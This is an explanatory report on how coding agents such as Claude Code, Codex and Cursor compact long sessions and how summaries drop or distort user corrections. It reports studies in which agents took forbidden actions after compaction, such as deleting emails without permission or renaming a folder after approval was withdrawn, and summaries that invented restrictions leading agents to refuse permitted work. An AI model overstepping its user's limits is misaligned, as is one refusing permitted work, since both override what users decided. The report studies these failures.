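# Loss of user corrections when coding agents compact their context

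## Context windows, compaction and user corrections

Coding agents, such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are programs that write, run and repair software at a user's request. Each pairs a large language model with software that reads files, edits them and runs commands based on the model's output. A session can last for hours, and its record eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once. The software then replaces the older conversation with a shorter version, usually a written summary, so the session can continue. Developers call this *compaction*.

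Users often correct these agents. A user might point out that the agent has been editing a generated file, or that the project uses a different test command, and the agent adjusts. If the summary leaves out the correction, the model no longer has it, and the agent may repeat the mistake.

### Why the whole conversation goes out with every request

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces more tokens, but it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Any appearance of memory within a session comes from the *harness*, the software around the model that runs its tools, assembles its context and triggers compaction. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, describe model calls as stateless, with the harness supplying the full context each time. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*,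 describes the same default, as well as a trial feature that lets Anthropic's server hold the conversation between requests. A stored conversation expires five minutes after its last use.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as two nested loops. The outer loop waits for a user message. The inner loop sends everything accumulated so far to the model, runs any tools the model requests, appends the results, and calls the model again, until the model replies without requesting a tool. In the paper's worked example, a user asks Codex to fix a TypeError in main.py. The first call leads to a command that prints the file, the second to a patch, and the third to a test run whose output is so long that the agent must compact before it can continue, even though the user has typed only one sentence.

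The input also grows from one user message to the next. The OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each new message is sent with the messages and tool calls from all previous turns. Providers avoid recomputing the part of the input that has not changed, but those tokens still take up room in the context window.

A model's *context window* is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can read at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for its older ones. A bigger window postpones compaction, but according to the same guide, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. So a harness may have reason to compact well before the window is full.

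### What fills the window

Before the user types anything, the context already includes the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions to the model), descriptions of the available tools, and the text of any instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the harness loads from disk. Park and colleagues counted about 4,100 tokens of system prompt and 8,700 of tool descriptions in Claude Code, and 6,100 and 5,300 in Codex. Each total is a little over 1% of a million-token window. The user's messages, the model's replies, and *tool output* follow. Tool output is the text that the agent's actions return, such as a file's contents or a test log.

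Tool output takes up most of the context. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, analysed 857 Claude Code sessions and found that tool results made up 79.4% of the conversation by size, the model's text 12.7%, and the user's text 7.9%. File reads alone produced three quarters of the tool output. All of those sessions came from one heavy user, so the exact split may not generalize, but other studies found a similar pattern. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) put tool output at around 84% of an average turn for SWE-agent, a research system. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined real sessions with newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also found that tool output had the largest share, and that this share kept growing during the session.

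Tool output takes up more of the context window than user messages because people type sentences and commands return whole files. In the sample Claude Code session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the user's two typed requests total 85 tokens, while the file reads, one search and one test run total roughly 8,700. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) mentions single runs of larger test suites that could consume 30,000 tokens. Park and colleagues estimate that agents on benchmark tasks later use only 27% of the tool-output tokens they receive.

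Most of the text that forces a compaction does not come from the user. A two-sentence correction might take 40 tokens, or 0.004% of a million-token window. Harnesses have plenty of room to keep such corrections, so lack of space does not explain their loss.

### Three forms of compaction

The crudest form of compaction drops old messages. One option in OpenAI's Assistants interface, for example, keeps only a set number of the most recent messages. A correction stays in the context word for word until enough newer messages follow it, then disappears completely, however important it was.

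A gentler form of compaction clears old tool output and leaves the rest of the conversation alone. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested a version of this in OpenCode, an open-source harness. This version works backwards through the history, keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output, and replaces each older result with a short placeholder. The tool name and call arguments remain, so the model still has a record of what the agent ran. Anthropic recommends clearing for results that the agent can fetch again. Corrections survive because clearing doesn't touch user messages. However, it only delays the context filling up, since messages and replies keep accumulating.

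The third form is a written summary, which is the default in most coding agents. The harness prompts a model, the *summarizer*, to describe the work so far. The summarizer is often the same model that does the task. The harness then starts a fresh context from the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. A summarizer can shorten, merge, rephrase or omit anything in the conversation. A correction can therefore be lost, as it can when the harness cuts off old messages, but it can also be altered. Some products combine methods. Claude Code, for example, tries steps that take less compute, such as compressing large tool outputs, before it summarizes.

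### The basic formula

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, give a compact notation for the process. Let H be the conversation history, ℓ(H) its length in tokens, L the size of the context window, and α the fraction of the window at which the harness acts. Compaction starts when

ℓ(H) ≥ αL

and the harness then replaces H with a shorter text, C(H). Salle and colleagues give 90–95% as the usual trigger. With α at 0.95, a 200,000-token window leads to compaction at 190,000 tokens.

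Let u be the user's next message and M the model. The reply is M(H + u) without compaction and M(C(H) + u) after it. Replies after compaction therefore depend only on C(H) and what follows it. A correction that C(H) omits can affect the agent again only if the user repeats it, the harness reloads an instruction file that contains it, or the agent reads it somewhere on disk.

Long sessions go through compaction more than once. The second compaction produces C(C(H) + N), where C(H) is the first summary and N is everything added since. The summarizer no longer has the original messages in H, only its summary of them. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that each further round can only discard more of the original information.

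The harness also has to produce C(H) before anyone knows what the user will ask next. A rule about database migrations may look irrelevant during work on page layout but matter a great deal two hours later. He et al. argue that such delayed relevance makes any one-time estimate of importance unreliable.

Deployed agents carry the old summary forward because writing a new one from the full history for every request would be slow and expensive. In an example that Tirmazi and colleagues work out for Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for each user query. A shorter summary would be faster and cheaper to write, but reading the history would still cost $8 at the standard price. Agents often keep the full history on disk, but outside the model's context.

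### Corrections and standing instructions

In this report, a *correction* is a user message telling the agent that something it did or planned is wrong and what to do instead. Researchers define the term slightly differently. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded coding sessions, distinguishes four kinds of pushback: correcting the agent, rejecting its work, interrupting it, and redirecting it to a different approach or task. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), which collected almost 18,000 real sessions from open-source developers, separates corrections from rejections and from reports that something failed.

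They estimate that Claude Code users push back after roughly 46% of prompts. The figure covers all three of their categories of pushback, so corrections alone are less common. A language model assigned the labels, and the logs came from developers who chose to publish them. Even so, a session long enough to need compaction will often contain several corrections.

Whether losing a correction matters depends on how long it was supposed to apply. In Bolin's example of a follow-up message, a user likes the agent's new diagram but complains that it "is missing the bike shed". Once the agent has added the bike shed, the summarizer could drop that correction and the diagram would still be right.

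Suppose a user says, "Don't edit the generated files, change the template." The agent can undo its edit in a minute, but the message also applies to every later edit in the session. It is a *standing instruction*, a user instruction that stays in force for later steps. Wang and colleagues use the term "side constraint" for much the same thing. By their definition, removing the constraint leaves the main goal of the task intact and changes only which ways of pursuing it are acceptable. The loss is therefore easy to miss, because an agent that has lost the rule about generated files can still make visible progress.

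Many corrections apply to later work even though the user doesn't say so. For example, a user might say "This project uses pnpm, not npm" after a command fails. The correction almost certainly applies to the next command too, but because the user didn't say "from now on", a summarizer could reasonably record it as a solved problem.

Only some standing instructions are corrections. Users often state rules in their first message, before the agent has done anything wrong. Most experiments on compaction test such upfront rules, or user instructions in general. A correction comes mid-session, between the error and its repair, which could make it more or less likely to appear in a summary. Results for standing instructions are evidence about corrections, but corrections may be lost at a different rate.

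### Code stays on disk, a spoken rule may not

Compaction changes what the model can read but not the user's files. Afterward, the agent can still open the source code, run the tests, look at the version history and work out most of what it had been doing. Salle and colleagues base their argument on this difference. In the benchmarks they studied, the goal is fixed and the agent's progress is saved in files, so most of what a summary omits can be recovered. Rules about how to work are an exception, since they may exist only in the conversation.

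After compaction, the repaired code is still there, but the user's explanation of why the first version was wrong, and what to avoid from then on, may be lost. Sometimes the agent can infer the rule from the code, as when every file in a folder already follows the naming style the user asked for. Prohibitions are harder to recover because obeying them leaves no trace. For example, a repository does not show which files the agent was told to leave alone. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes the loss of user preferences from earlier instructions as a common experience in sessions that a person steers.

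### Lost instructions and ignored instructions

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context, and context rot makes this more likely in long sessions, with or without compaction. Researchers therefore measure both *retention*, the share of standing instructions still in the context after compaction, and *compliance*, the share of cases in which the agent follows the instruction.

Both failures occurred in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, though it tested a standing instruction rather than a correction. The user asked an email assistant built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. After compaction, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those sessions and kept it in the other two. When the researchers reran the sessions and restated the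 instruction directly after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 of 100, so a missing instruction cannot explain those cases.

Keeping the user's exact words in the context prevents compaction from losing a correction. If the model ignores a correction that is still in the context, the remedy is a model that follows instructions more reliably or software that blocks the forbidden action. The two failures look alike to the user because the corrected error comes back in both cases. Telling them apart requires checking whether the instruction is in the compacted context, but according to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't show the summarization in the user's terminal.

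## How Claude Code, Codex and Cursor compact a session

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor handle the user's messages differently when they compact a session. Claude Code relies on the summarizer to retain their content. Codex, in one of its two procedures, copies recent user messages into the new context unchanged. Cursor saves the old conversation to a file that the agent can search. The companies revise these procedures often, so these details may be out of date within months.

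Compaction usually starts while the agent is working. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses records of coding-agent sessions, found that 82.5% of Codex compactions and 67.0% of Claude Code compactions began after a tool call, and the rest began at a user message. So the user usually has no chance to repeat a correction before the agent takes its next step.

### Claude Code: when it compacts

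The length at which Claude Code compacts a session depends on the model. By default, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration* in November 2026, it compacts at about 967,000 tokens (96.7% of the window) for models with a built-in million-token window, such as the Fable models and Opus 4.7 and later. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, it compacts at 200,000 tokens unless the user has selected their million-token versions. Claude Code also assumes a 200,000-token window for any model name it doesn't recognize, which can happen when a company routes requests through its own server under a custom name. If that model actually has a million-token window, sessions compact at about a fifth of their possible length until someone corrects the setting. Users can also set their own trigger, from 100,000 tokens up to the size of the window.

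Claude Code sometimes compacts a session that has plenty of room left. Anthropic calls this idle compaction, and in November 2026 it was on by default. It applies when all of the following hold:

- The conversation has reached 200,000 tokens.
- About an hour has passed since the last request, and the computer has stayed awake.
- Automatic compaction is on, and the user is in an interactive session in the terminal, the VS Code extension or the desktop app.
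- The session uses the one-hour version of prompt caching, which spares the provider from recomputing unchanged text.

Claude Code writes the summary shortly before the cache expires and sends it with the user's next message in place of the full history, presumably to save the cost of processing several hundred thousand tokens again. If a user corrects the agent at 250,000 tokens and goes to lunch, the correction may exist only in summarized form when they return, even though three quarters of the window was empty.

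### Claude Code: what the summarizer reads and writes

Claude Code's summarizer receives the whole conversation, so a first compaction includes even corrections from the opening minutes. Users can name backup models for when the main one is unavailable, but for compaction Claude Code skips any backup with a smaller context window because, Anthropic explains, such a model would have to cut off part of the conversation before summarizing it. If every backup is too small, compaction fails with an error and the user can try again.

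In May 2026, Anthropic listed what the summary contains: the user's requests and intent, key technical concepts, files examined or modified with important code, errors and how the agent fixed them, pending tasks, and current work. In its illustrated example, Anthropic assumes a summary about 12% as long as the conversation it replaces.

A fuller account dates from December 2025, when AtlantisPleb (2025), in *Compaction prompt from Claude Code v2.0.69*, published the instructions that Claude Code then gave the summarizer. They call for a chronological analysis of the conversation, followed by a summary in nine sections:

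1. The user's requests and intent
2. Technical concepts
3. Files and code
4. Errors and fixes
5. Problem solving
6. All user messages
7. Pending tasks
8. Current work
9. An optional next step

A correction could appear in the first, fourth or sixth of these sections. Under "Errors and fixes", the prompt directs the summarizer to user feedback, "especially if the user told you to do something differently", and the instructions for the preliminary analysis repeat those words. The wording refers specifically to corrections rather than to user instructions in general. The "All user messages" section must include every user message that isn't a tool result, because the prompt considers these messages critical for understanding feedback and changing intent.

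However, the prompt does not require the summarizer to copy those messages word for word. It requires exact quotes only under "Optional next step", where quotes from the most recent conversation are meant to keep the agent's idea of the task from drifting. The summarizer can therefore paraphrase a correction from three hours earlier, or reduce it to half a bullet point about a bug the agent has already fixed. None of the summary's nine sections is for rules that still apply.

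Anthropic's shorter description from May 2026 doesn't mention a list of user messages. Either the company had dropped that section by then or the description leaves it out.

### Claude Code: what comes back unchanged

Anthropic describes no allowance for keeping user messages verbatim. The exact text that returns after compaction comes mostly from files. According to the May and November 2026 versions of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code treats each kind of material as follows:

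- **The system prompt** stays as it was, because it was never part of the conversation.
- **The CLAUDE.md file in the project's root folder**, along with rules that apply to the whole project, reloads from disk. Since at least November 2026, an AGENTS.md file can take the place of CLAUDE.md.
- **Auto memory** also reloads. These are notes that the model writes for itself about build commands, patterns in the code and mistakes to avoid. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first.
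- **Rules tied to particular file paths, and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders**, disappear into the summary. They return the next time the agent works on a file they cover.
- **Skills**, which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of task, come back if the session has used them, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total. Claude Code cuts long ones from the end and drops the oldest first.
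- **Recent files** come back too. Claude Code re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. A file of more than 5,000 tokens returns only as a path.

A path-specific rule is usually missing only briefly after compaction, since it reloads as soon as the agent opens a relevant file. But the agent may plan its next steps before then, without taking the rule into account.

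Auto memory could preserve a correction that the user typed only once, if the model wrote it down. Re-reading files helps only if the correction visibly changed the code.

Re-read files and skills can together restore up to 50,000 tokens of exact text to the context, far more than a session's corrections would take up.

Idle compaction is easier to check than ordinary compaction in the VS Code extension and the desktop app. As of November 2026, both show a notice with a summary after an idle compaction, while the terminal shows a single line.

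### Codex: two procedures

Codex compacts a session on OpenAI's servers if OpenAI provides the model, and in the harness on the user's machine if another provider does. *Codex Compression (Compaction)* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026) traces both procedures through Codex's open-source code as of 4 March 2026.

Both had the same default trigger, 90% of the context window, which is 180,000 tokens for a 200,000-token window. Users could lower the limit but not raise it. Codex checked the limit before each new user message and during a task whenever the model had more tool calls to make. A later analysis in Chinese, *OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*, shows code with a second way of counting tokens toward the limit. This method excludes a cached stretch at the start of the context, so compaction can happen later.

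The local procedure has four steps:

1. The harness adds a request for a summary to the end of the conversation and sends it all to the model that has been doing the task. If the conversation is too long, the harness removes the oldest items one at a time until it fits.
2. The model writes what the prompt calls a handoff summary, meant for another model that will resume the task. The prompt is only about 60 words long. It lists progress and key decisions, "important context, constraints, or user preferences", remaining steps, and any critical data or references.
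3. The harness collects the user's own messages, starting with the newest, up to a total of 20,000 tokens.
4. The harness discards the old history. The new one consists of those user messages in their original order, followed by the summary, with a short preface explaining that another model began the work.

The phrase "constraints, or user preferences" covers standing instructions in general. Unlike the Claude Code prompt from December 2025, it doesn't specifically mention times when the user told the agent to change course. A specific mention is less necessary here because the third step preserves the correction itself, whatever the summarizer writes.

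### How far 20,000 tokens go

Codex's 20,000-token limit for user messages would hold 500 corrections of 40 tokens each, but pasted error logs and specifications count towards it too. In the Claude Code sessions that Mason analysed, user text made up 7.9% of the conversation. At that rate, a session that compacts at 180,000 tokens contains about 14,000 tokens of user text, and Codex would keep all of it. A session that compacts at 900,000 tokens contains about 71,000, and Codex would keep only the most recent 28%, losing the earliest instructions.

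Mason's sessions came from one person, so these figures are rough. Still, a fixed allowance covers a smaller share of the session as context windows grow, and a single long paste can use up most of the allowance.

Each time the harness compacts the session, it collects the user messages, skipping old summaries, and copies those messages forward. A correction therefore keeps its exact wording until newer messages push it past the limit. The harness summarizes the rest of the conversation again at each compaction.

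A user's message can lose its meaning even when it is kept in full, because compaction removes the agent's replies and actions from the history. "No, not like that" may remain without the thing the user was objecting to, so the model depends on the summary to know what was wrong. A correction such as "Use pnpm in this project, not npm" is still clear on its own.

### Codex on OpenAI's servers

The server procedure replaced an earlier one in which the user had to type /compact and Codex continued from the resulting summary. Bolin wrote that by January 2026, once a conversation passed the limit, Codex automatically sent it to a dedicated OpenAI service. The service returns a shorter list of items that replaces the old context. One item is an encrypted block that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation. OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction*,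 as of April 2026, describes the block as opaque and not intended for people to interpret.

So neither users nor outside researchers can check whether the block contains a correction. They can only test for it by watching what the agent does next.

The guide adds that the new context can also contain items retained from the old one, but it doesn't specify which. sam-saffron-jarvis found that the harness in the March 2026 code keeps genuine user messages that the server returns and drops developer messages. A correction may well stay word for word on this path too, but OpenAI doesn't promise that it will. The 20,000-token allowance is part of the local procedure only, so people who use Codex with OpenAI's own service can't count on it.

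After either procedure, Codex restores the material it places before a user's first message. According to Bolin, this includes the permissions that govern shell commands, any developer instructions from the user's configuration file, user instructions gathered from several sources, and the current folder and shell. The user instructions include files such as AGENTS.md. If compaction happens between turns, Codex rebuilds this material with the next message. If it happens during a turn, Codex inserts the material just before the user's latest message, so that the request in progress stays near the end of the context.

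### OpenAI's warning about repeated compaction

In the March 2026 code, each manual compaction ends with a notice: "Long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate." OpenAI then advises starting a new thread when possible, to keep threads small and targeted.

OpenAI's *Prompting*, part of the Codex documentation as of May 2026, describes compaction more favorably. It says that Codex summarizes relevant information and discards less relevant details, and that with repeated compaction it can keep working on complex tasks over many steps. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can keep making progress after it has lost track of how the user wanted the work done.

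The same documentation describes Goal mode, in which the user sets a lasting objective that Codex uses to decide what to do next and whether the task is complete. Users can edit the goal or send follow-up messages to adjust constraints, such as by ruling out an approach. OpenAI does not say that these messages become part of the goal, so whether a correction sent this way survives may depend on compaction, as it does for any other message.

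### Cursor: trigger and summary

Cursor offers models from several companies as well as its own, called Composer, and the size of the context window depends on the model selected. In a forum thread from mid-2026, *Context keeps summarizing at 10-20% of total context window*, a user complained that the agent kept summarizing early and then seemed to forget what it had just read. Support replied that the million-token window requires both Max Mode and the million-token version of a model. Otherwise, frontier models run with 200,000 to 300,000 tokens and Composer 2.5 with 200,000.

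Summarization starts when the active context window, whatever its size, is nearly full. A full 200,000-token window holds 20% of a million tokens, which fits what the user saw. According to the reply, the window filled so quickly because of tool output; a single search had returned more than a million characters.

Cursor's Composer model writes its own summaries. Cassano and Rush describe the procedure in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, an undated post from when Cursor was training Composer 2. Once the context reaches a fixed length, the harness inserts a request that contains little more than "Please summarize the conversation". Composer can reason about what to include before it writes the summary, which averages about 1,000 tokens. The harness also adds some state, including the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

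Cursor can use such a short prompt because it trained Composer on this step. The prompt contains no guidance about corrections, so whether one survives depends on what the model learned to keep during training. Cursor's summaries also have less room than the other products' summaries. Ten corrections of 40 tokens each would take up 40% of an average Cursor summary.

Cassano and Rush reproduce one summary, from a test in which Composer had to get the game *Doom* running on a simulated processor. It condenses more than 100,000 tokens of work under headings for the user's goal, what the agent had implemented, errors and fixes, what was still broken, and file paths. The summary records technical findings in detail, such as an instruction not to strip the compiled program. However, the benchmark supplied a single opening request and nobody corrected the agent along the way, so the example is no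 evidence of whether Composer's summaries preserve user corrections.

*Dynamic context discovery*, a post by Katz that is also undated, describes the same basic step for Cursor's other models, but doesn't specify which model writes the summary or what instructions it receives. According to the post, Cursor postpones this step by saving long output from shell commands and outside tools to files, and the agent reads only the parts it needs.

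### Cursor: the searchable history

Katz acknowledges that summarization loses information and that the agent may forget crucial details of its task. To compensate, Cursor saves the chat history as a file and gives the agent a reference to it, so the agent can search the file if the summary lacks something. Every correction, even one from the start of the session, remains available in the user's exact words without taking up space in the context.

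Katz says the agent can search the history when it knows that it needs missing details. This is a weakness, because an agent whose summary omits a rule about generated files has no particular reason to suspect that the rule exists, and will probably edit the file. The history is more useful when the summary retains some trace of the correction, such as a note that the user objected to an earlier change.

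An older Cursor feature let users attach a past chat to a new conversation. Cursor found that the model was receiving only the old chat's title, without the summary that was supposed to accompany it, and was guessing at the contents. Cursor removed the feature, and a staff member explained the decision in *CRITICAL*, a forum thread about Cursor 2.0. The suggested replacement was the /summarize command, which lets users manually start the same summarization that runs automatically near the context limit.

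Cursor users can also store rules in files. A rule can apply in every chat, when a file matches a pattern, when the agent judges the rule's description relevant, or only when the user mentions it by name. Katz distinguishes static context, which Cursor always includes, from material that the agent looks up as needed. This suggests that a rule that applies in every chat should still be there after a summary. A rule that was loaded because of a particular file or mention is less certain to remain, like Claude Code's path-specific rules, and Katz doesn't say whether Cursor reloads it.

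Composer's summaries are readable text, unlike the encrypted block in Codex. Neither Cursor post explains whether users can open the summaries in the product.

### Where a typed correction can survive

Suppose the user has typed a correction in the chat and done nothing else to save it. After compaction, it could still be in any of these places:

| Place | Claude Code (Dec 2025 to Nov 2026) | Codex, local procedure (Mar 2026) | Codex, OpenAI's servers (Jan to Apr 2026) | Cursor (up to mid-2026) |
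| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The user's exact words in the context | No stated allowance | Yes, within the latest 20,000 tokens of user messages | Possibly; OpenAI does not specify which items the server retains | No stated allowance |
| The summary | Yes; the December 2025 prompt called for all user messages and stressed corrections | Yes; the prompt calls for constraints and preferences | Possibly, inside an encrypted block | Yes, but Composer's summaries average only about 1,000 tokens |
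| Notes or plans that the agent keeps | Auto memory, if the model recorded the correction | None described | None described | The plan or task list, if the model recorded the correction there |
| Files on disk | Up to five recent files, if the correction shows in the code | The corrected code, if the agent opens it again | The corrected code, if the agent opens it again | The full chat history, if the agent searches it |
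| Whether the user can read the result | Not in the terminal; a summary appears in VS Code and the desktop app after idle compaction | The summary is plain text in the session history | The encrypted block is unreadable | The summary is plain text, but access to it is unclear |

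## How a summary drops or distorts a correction

A summary can be accurate in almost every line and still leave the agent likely to repeat a mistake the user has corrected. The session below is a constructed example. Its summary follows a real template from OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, which Wang and colleagues used in their experiments. The template has fixed headings, including goals, constraints and preferences, progress, and next steps.

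### A constructed session

A user asks a coding agent to add a leave report to a company's staff-records application, with a file export and a weekly email to managers. The user wants the export to write one row at a time because the table is large. Over the next three hours, five things happen:

1. The agent looks up staff by the column id. The user objects: "Use employee_id, not id. The id values change whenever we re-import the data." The agent changes the query and the tests pass.
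2. The agent creates a migration, a script that changes the structure of the database. The user writes, "Leave the migrations folder alone." The agent deletes the new file before committing it.
3. The user mentions that managers will see the report on their dashboard instead of getting it by email.
4. The agent asks whether it may delete an outdated test file, staff_2019.csv. The user agrees.
5. The agent proposes an export that loads the whole table into memory first. The user replies, "No, do it the way I said before."

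A test run then prints a long log, and the harness compacts the session before the agent has started on the export. The summarizer might plausibly write this:

> Goal: Add a leave report to the staff application, with an export and a weekly email to managers.
>
> Constraints and preferences: User prefers employee_id in the report query.
>
> Done: Built the report page. Fixed a wrong column in the query. Removed an unneeded migration. Deleted outdated test data with the user's approval.
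>
> In progress: Export. User rejected the first approach.
>
> Next steps: Finish the export. Add the weekly email. Speed up the report query, which takes nine seconds. Delete the remaining outdated test data.

### What the agent can still infer

The first correction is visible in the code, so the agent will probably copy employee_id from the report query when it writes the export. But the id column still exists, and the summary leaves out what is wrong with it. If the agent later works on an older part of the application that uses id, it will find two conventions in the code and only a mild preference about one query in the summary. It could reasonably choose id, and everything would work until the next re-import.

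The second correction left nothing on disk. The migrations folder looks the same as before the session, and the version history has no record of the agent's file because the agent never committed it. The summary's line "Removed an unneeded migration" is true, but it describes a finished event. The summary's next steps include speeding up a slow query, which usually means adding a database index through a migration, so following them leads the agent back to the folder.

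The third correction depended on two other messages. "No" referred to the agent's proposal, and "the way I said before" referred to the user's opening request. The summary contains neither message, and "the first approach" could even mean writing one row at a time, since that idea came up first. An exact copy of the correction wouldn't help by itself. Codex's local procedure, which keeps recent user messages, might also keep the opening request, which would let the agent work out what to do. Otherwise the agent has to ask the user or guess.

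### Seven forms of loss

The example contains seven kinds of damage. The studies used for the last column cover standing instructions, rules and approvals in general, and none counts corrections separately.

| Form of loss | In the constructed summary | Evidence |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Omission | No rule about the migrations folder | Measured for standing instructions |
| Weakening into a preference or a past event | "User prefers employee_id"; "Removed an unneeded migration" | Not measured separately |
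| Loss of scope | employee_id applies only to the report query | Measured for approval rules that became too broad; otherwise reasoning |
| Loss of the reason | Nothing about id values changing | Reasoning only |
| Loss of what the correction referred to | "User rejected the first approach" | Reasoning only |
| Revival of a withdrawn request | The weekly email | Measured for withdrawn approvals; indirect for requests |
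| Attachment of an old approval to a new action | Permission to delete one file leads to deleting "the remaining outdated test data" | Measured, mostly in small models |

### Rules that disappear or weaken

Summaries that lose a standing instruction usually omit it rather than contradict it. Salle and colleagues had a language model compare each of 269 instructions from real Claude Code sessions with the next compaction summary and label it preserved, dropped or contradicted. The model labeled only three as contradicted.

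None of those labels was specifically for a weakened rule. The model had to mark an instruction as preserved if an agent reading only the summary would still follow it, and "User prefers employee_id" might pass or fail that test. Wang and colleagues' method also has no separate category for weakened rules. It counts a rule as lost if the wording has become too weak to recognize as a lasting instruction, and as retained if the weakening is milder. Published retention rates therefore count both omission and severe weakening as losses, and don't show how common weakening is.

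Compaction prompts may make summarizers more likely to confuse constraints with preferences. OpenClaw's template puts both under one heading, and the Codex prompt and the OpenCode prompt that Salle and colleagues used also mention them together. A summarizer can follow any of these prompts without deciding whether "leave the migrations folder alone" is a constraint or a preference.

The difference in wording probably matters to the model that reads the summary. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that language models treat words such as "must" as a strong sign of obligation. Replacing them with weaker words such as "recommend" or "want" often substantially reduced how much obligation the models inferred, even where a real duty existed. The experiment tested moral judgments, so it is only indirect evidence about coding agents.

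In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a progress summary can keep the task coherent while omitting its limits. They deliberately removed the prohibitions from their test summaries, so their experiments can't show how often a summarizer omits them on its own. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, ordinary compaction produced one summary that dropped the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

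A summary like that might be worse than no information at all, though the evidence is thin. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, compacted the session, and then asked for something the rule forbade. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 59% of runs, compared with 37% when it had never received the rule. Chen attributes this to the summary making the pending task look normal while discarding the rule. However, each figure comes from 27 runs, and the order was reversed across all seven models, with agents breaking the rule in 30% of runs after compaction and 47% when they had never received it.

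### Lost scope, reasons and references

A summary can narrow a rule's scope, as with employee_id above, or widen it. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured how summaries widened rules about approval. Small open-weight models worked on simulated record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, wrote a summary partway through, and continued from it. Each task had a fixed list of what was allowed, what was forbidden and what needed approval, so Chu could check the summaries against it.

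On the tasks reserved for testing, two AI readers confirmed a false restriction in 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b. The true rates may be higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. Of 76 false restrictions that Chu examined more closely, 59 came after the system had refused a request. In one case, the agent asked to publish to the wrong target, "release notes for version 4.2", and the system refused. The summary then included an instruction to get explicit approval before publishing the release notes, which needed no approval.

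A summary could broaden a user's correction in the same way. If "leave the migrations folder alone" became "don't change anything related to the database", the agent might refuse to fix the slow query, even by rewriting it.

There is less evidence about summaries that narrow a correction's scope or drop its exceptions. Zahn and Chana (2026) argue in *Facts as First Class Objects* that compression keeps broad patterns and first discards fine distinctions and exceptions to general rules. Their experiments tested recall of facts, so it is a plausible guess that the same happens to user instructions.

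No study here measured whether summaries lose what a correction referred to or the user's reasons for it. OpenClaw's template includes a brief rationale beside each key decision but not beside each constraint, and it has no heading for approaches the user rejected. Without the reason, the agent can mistake a rejected approach for a new idea. In the constructed session, the agent first chose id because it is the shorter name and the obvious column to try.

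In the closest experiment, Salle and colleagues removed most of the agent's own reasoning from the history before the summarizer read it. GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. Some models apparently depend on a record of why they made earlier choices. It is unknown whether they depend on the user's reasons in the same way.

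### Withdrawn requests and stretched approvals

Chu also found false approvals in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. In eight of the nine confirmed cases from a first set of tasks, used to develop the method, the summary either extended an approval to delete one record to other records or described a pending request as approved. In the later sets, 18 of 42 cases involved an approval that someone had already withdrawn. Another 21 followed a comment from someone with no authority to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval".

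In one session, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. According to the summary, he had approved it on condition that a maintenance window was open. The agent then renamed the folder in two of four runs.

To test whether such sentences caused the unauthorized actions, Chu replaced them with neutral filler and reran the agents from the same point. Unauthorized actions fell from 24 of 120 runs to 7, and to none when the agents had the full history. Chu combined two sets of runs after seeing the results, and a later, smaller set showed a weaker effect (from 17 of 48 runs to 11). Larger models also wrote false approvals, in 0.2% of summaries for gpt-oss-120b and 0.9% for Qwen3-235B, but never acted on them in Chu's reruns. Almost all of those cases came from a single task on which the smaller model had rarely acted either, so they are weak evidence on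 whether larger models are safer.

*When Memory Becomes Authority*, by Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a related problem, called authority collapse, in agents that keep long-term notes. A note preserves a statement but loses the details about its source that limited what the statement could authorize. A compaction summary could do the same if it recorded the agent's own guess, or a comment in a file, as the user's decision. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) lists a similar fault among the summary errors in 15 failed agent runs, where summaries made definite claims about ambiguous information.

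Requests are harder to track than approvals because users often withdraw them indirectly. In the constructed session, the user never cancelled the weekly email and only mentioned that managers would use the dashboard. *STALE* (2026), a study of agents' memories about their users, tests for this pattern, in which a later statement makes an earlier one invalid without directly contradicting it.

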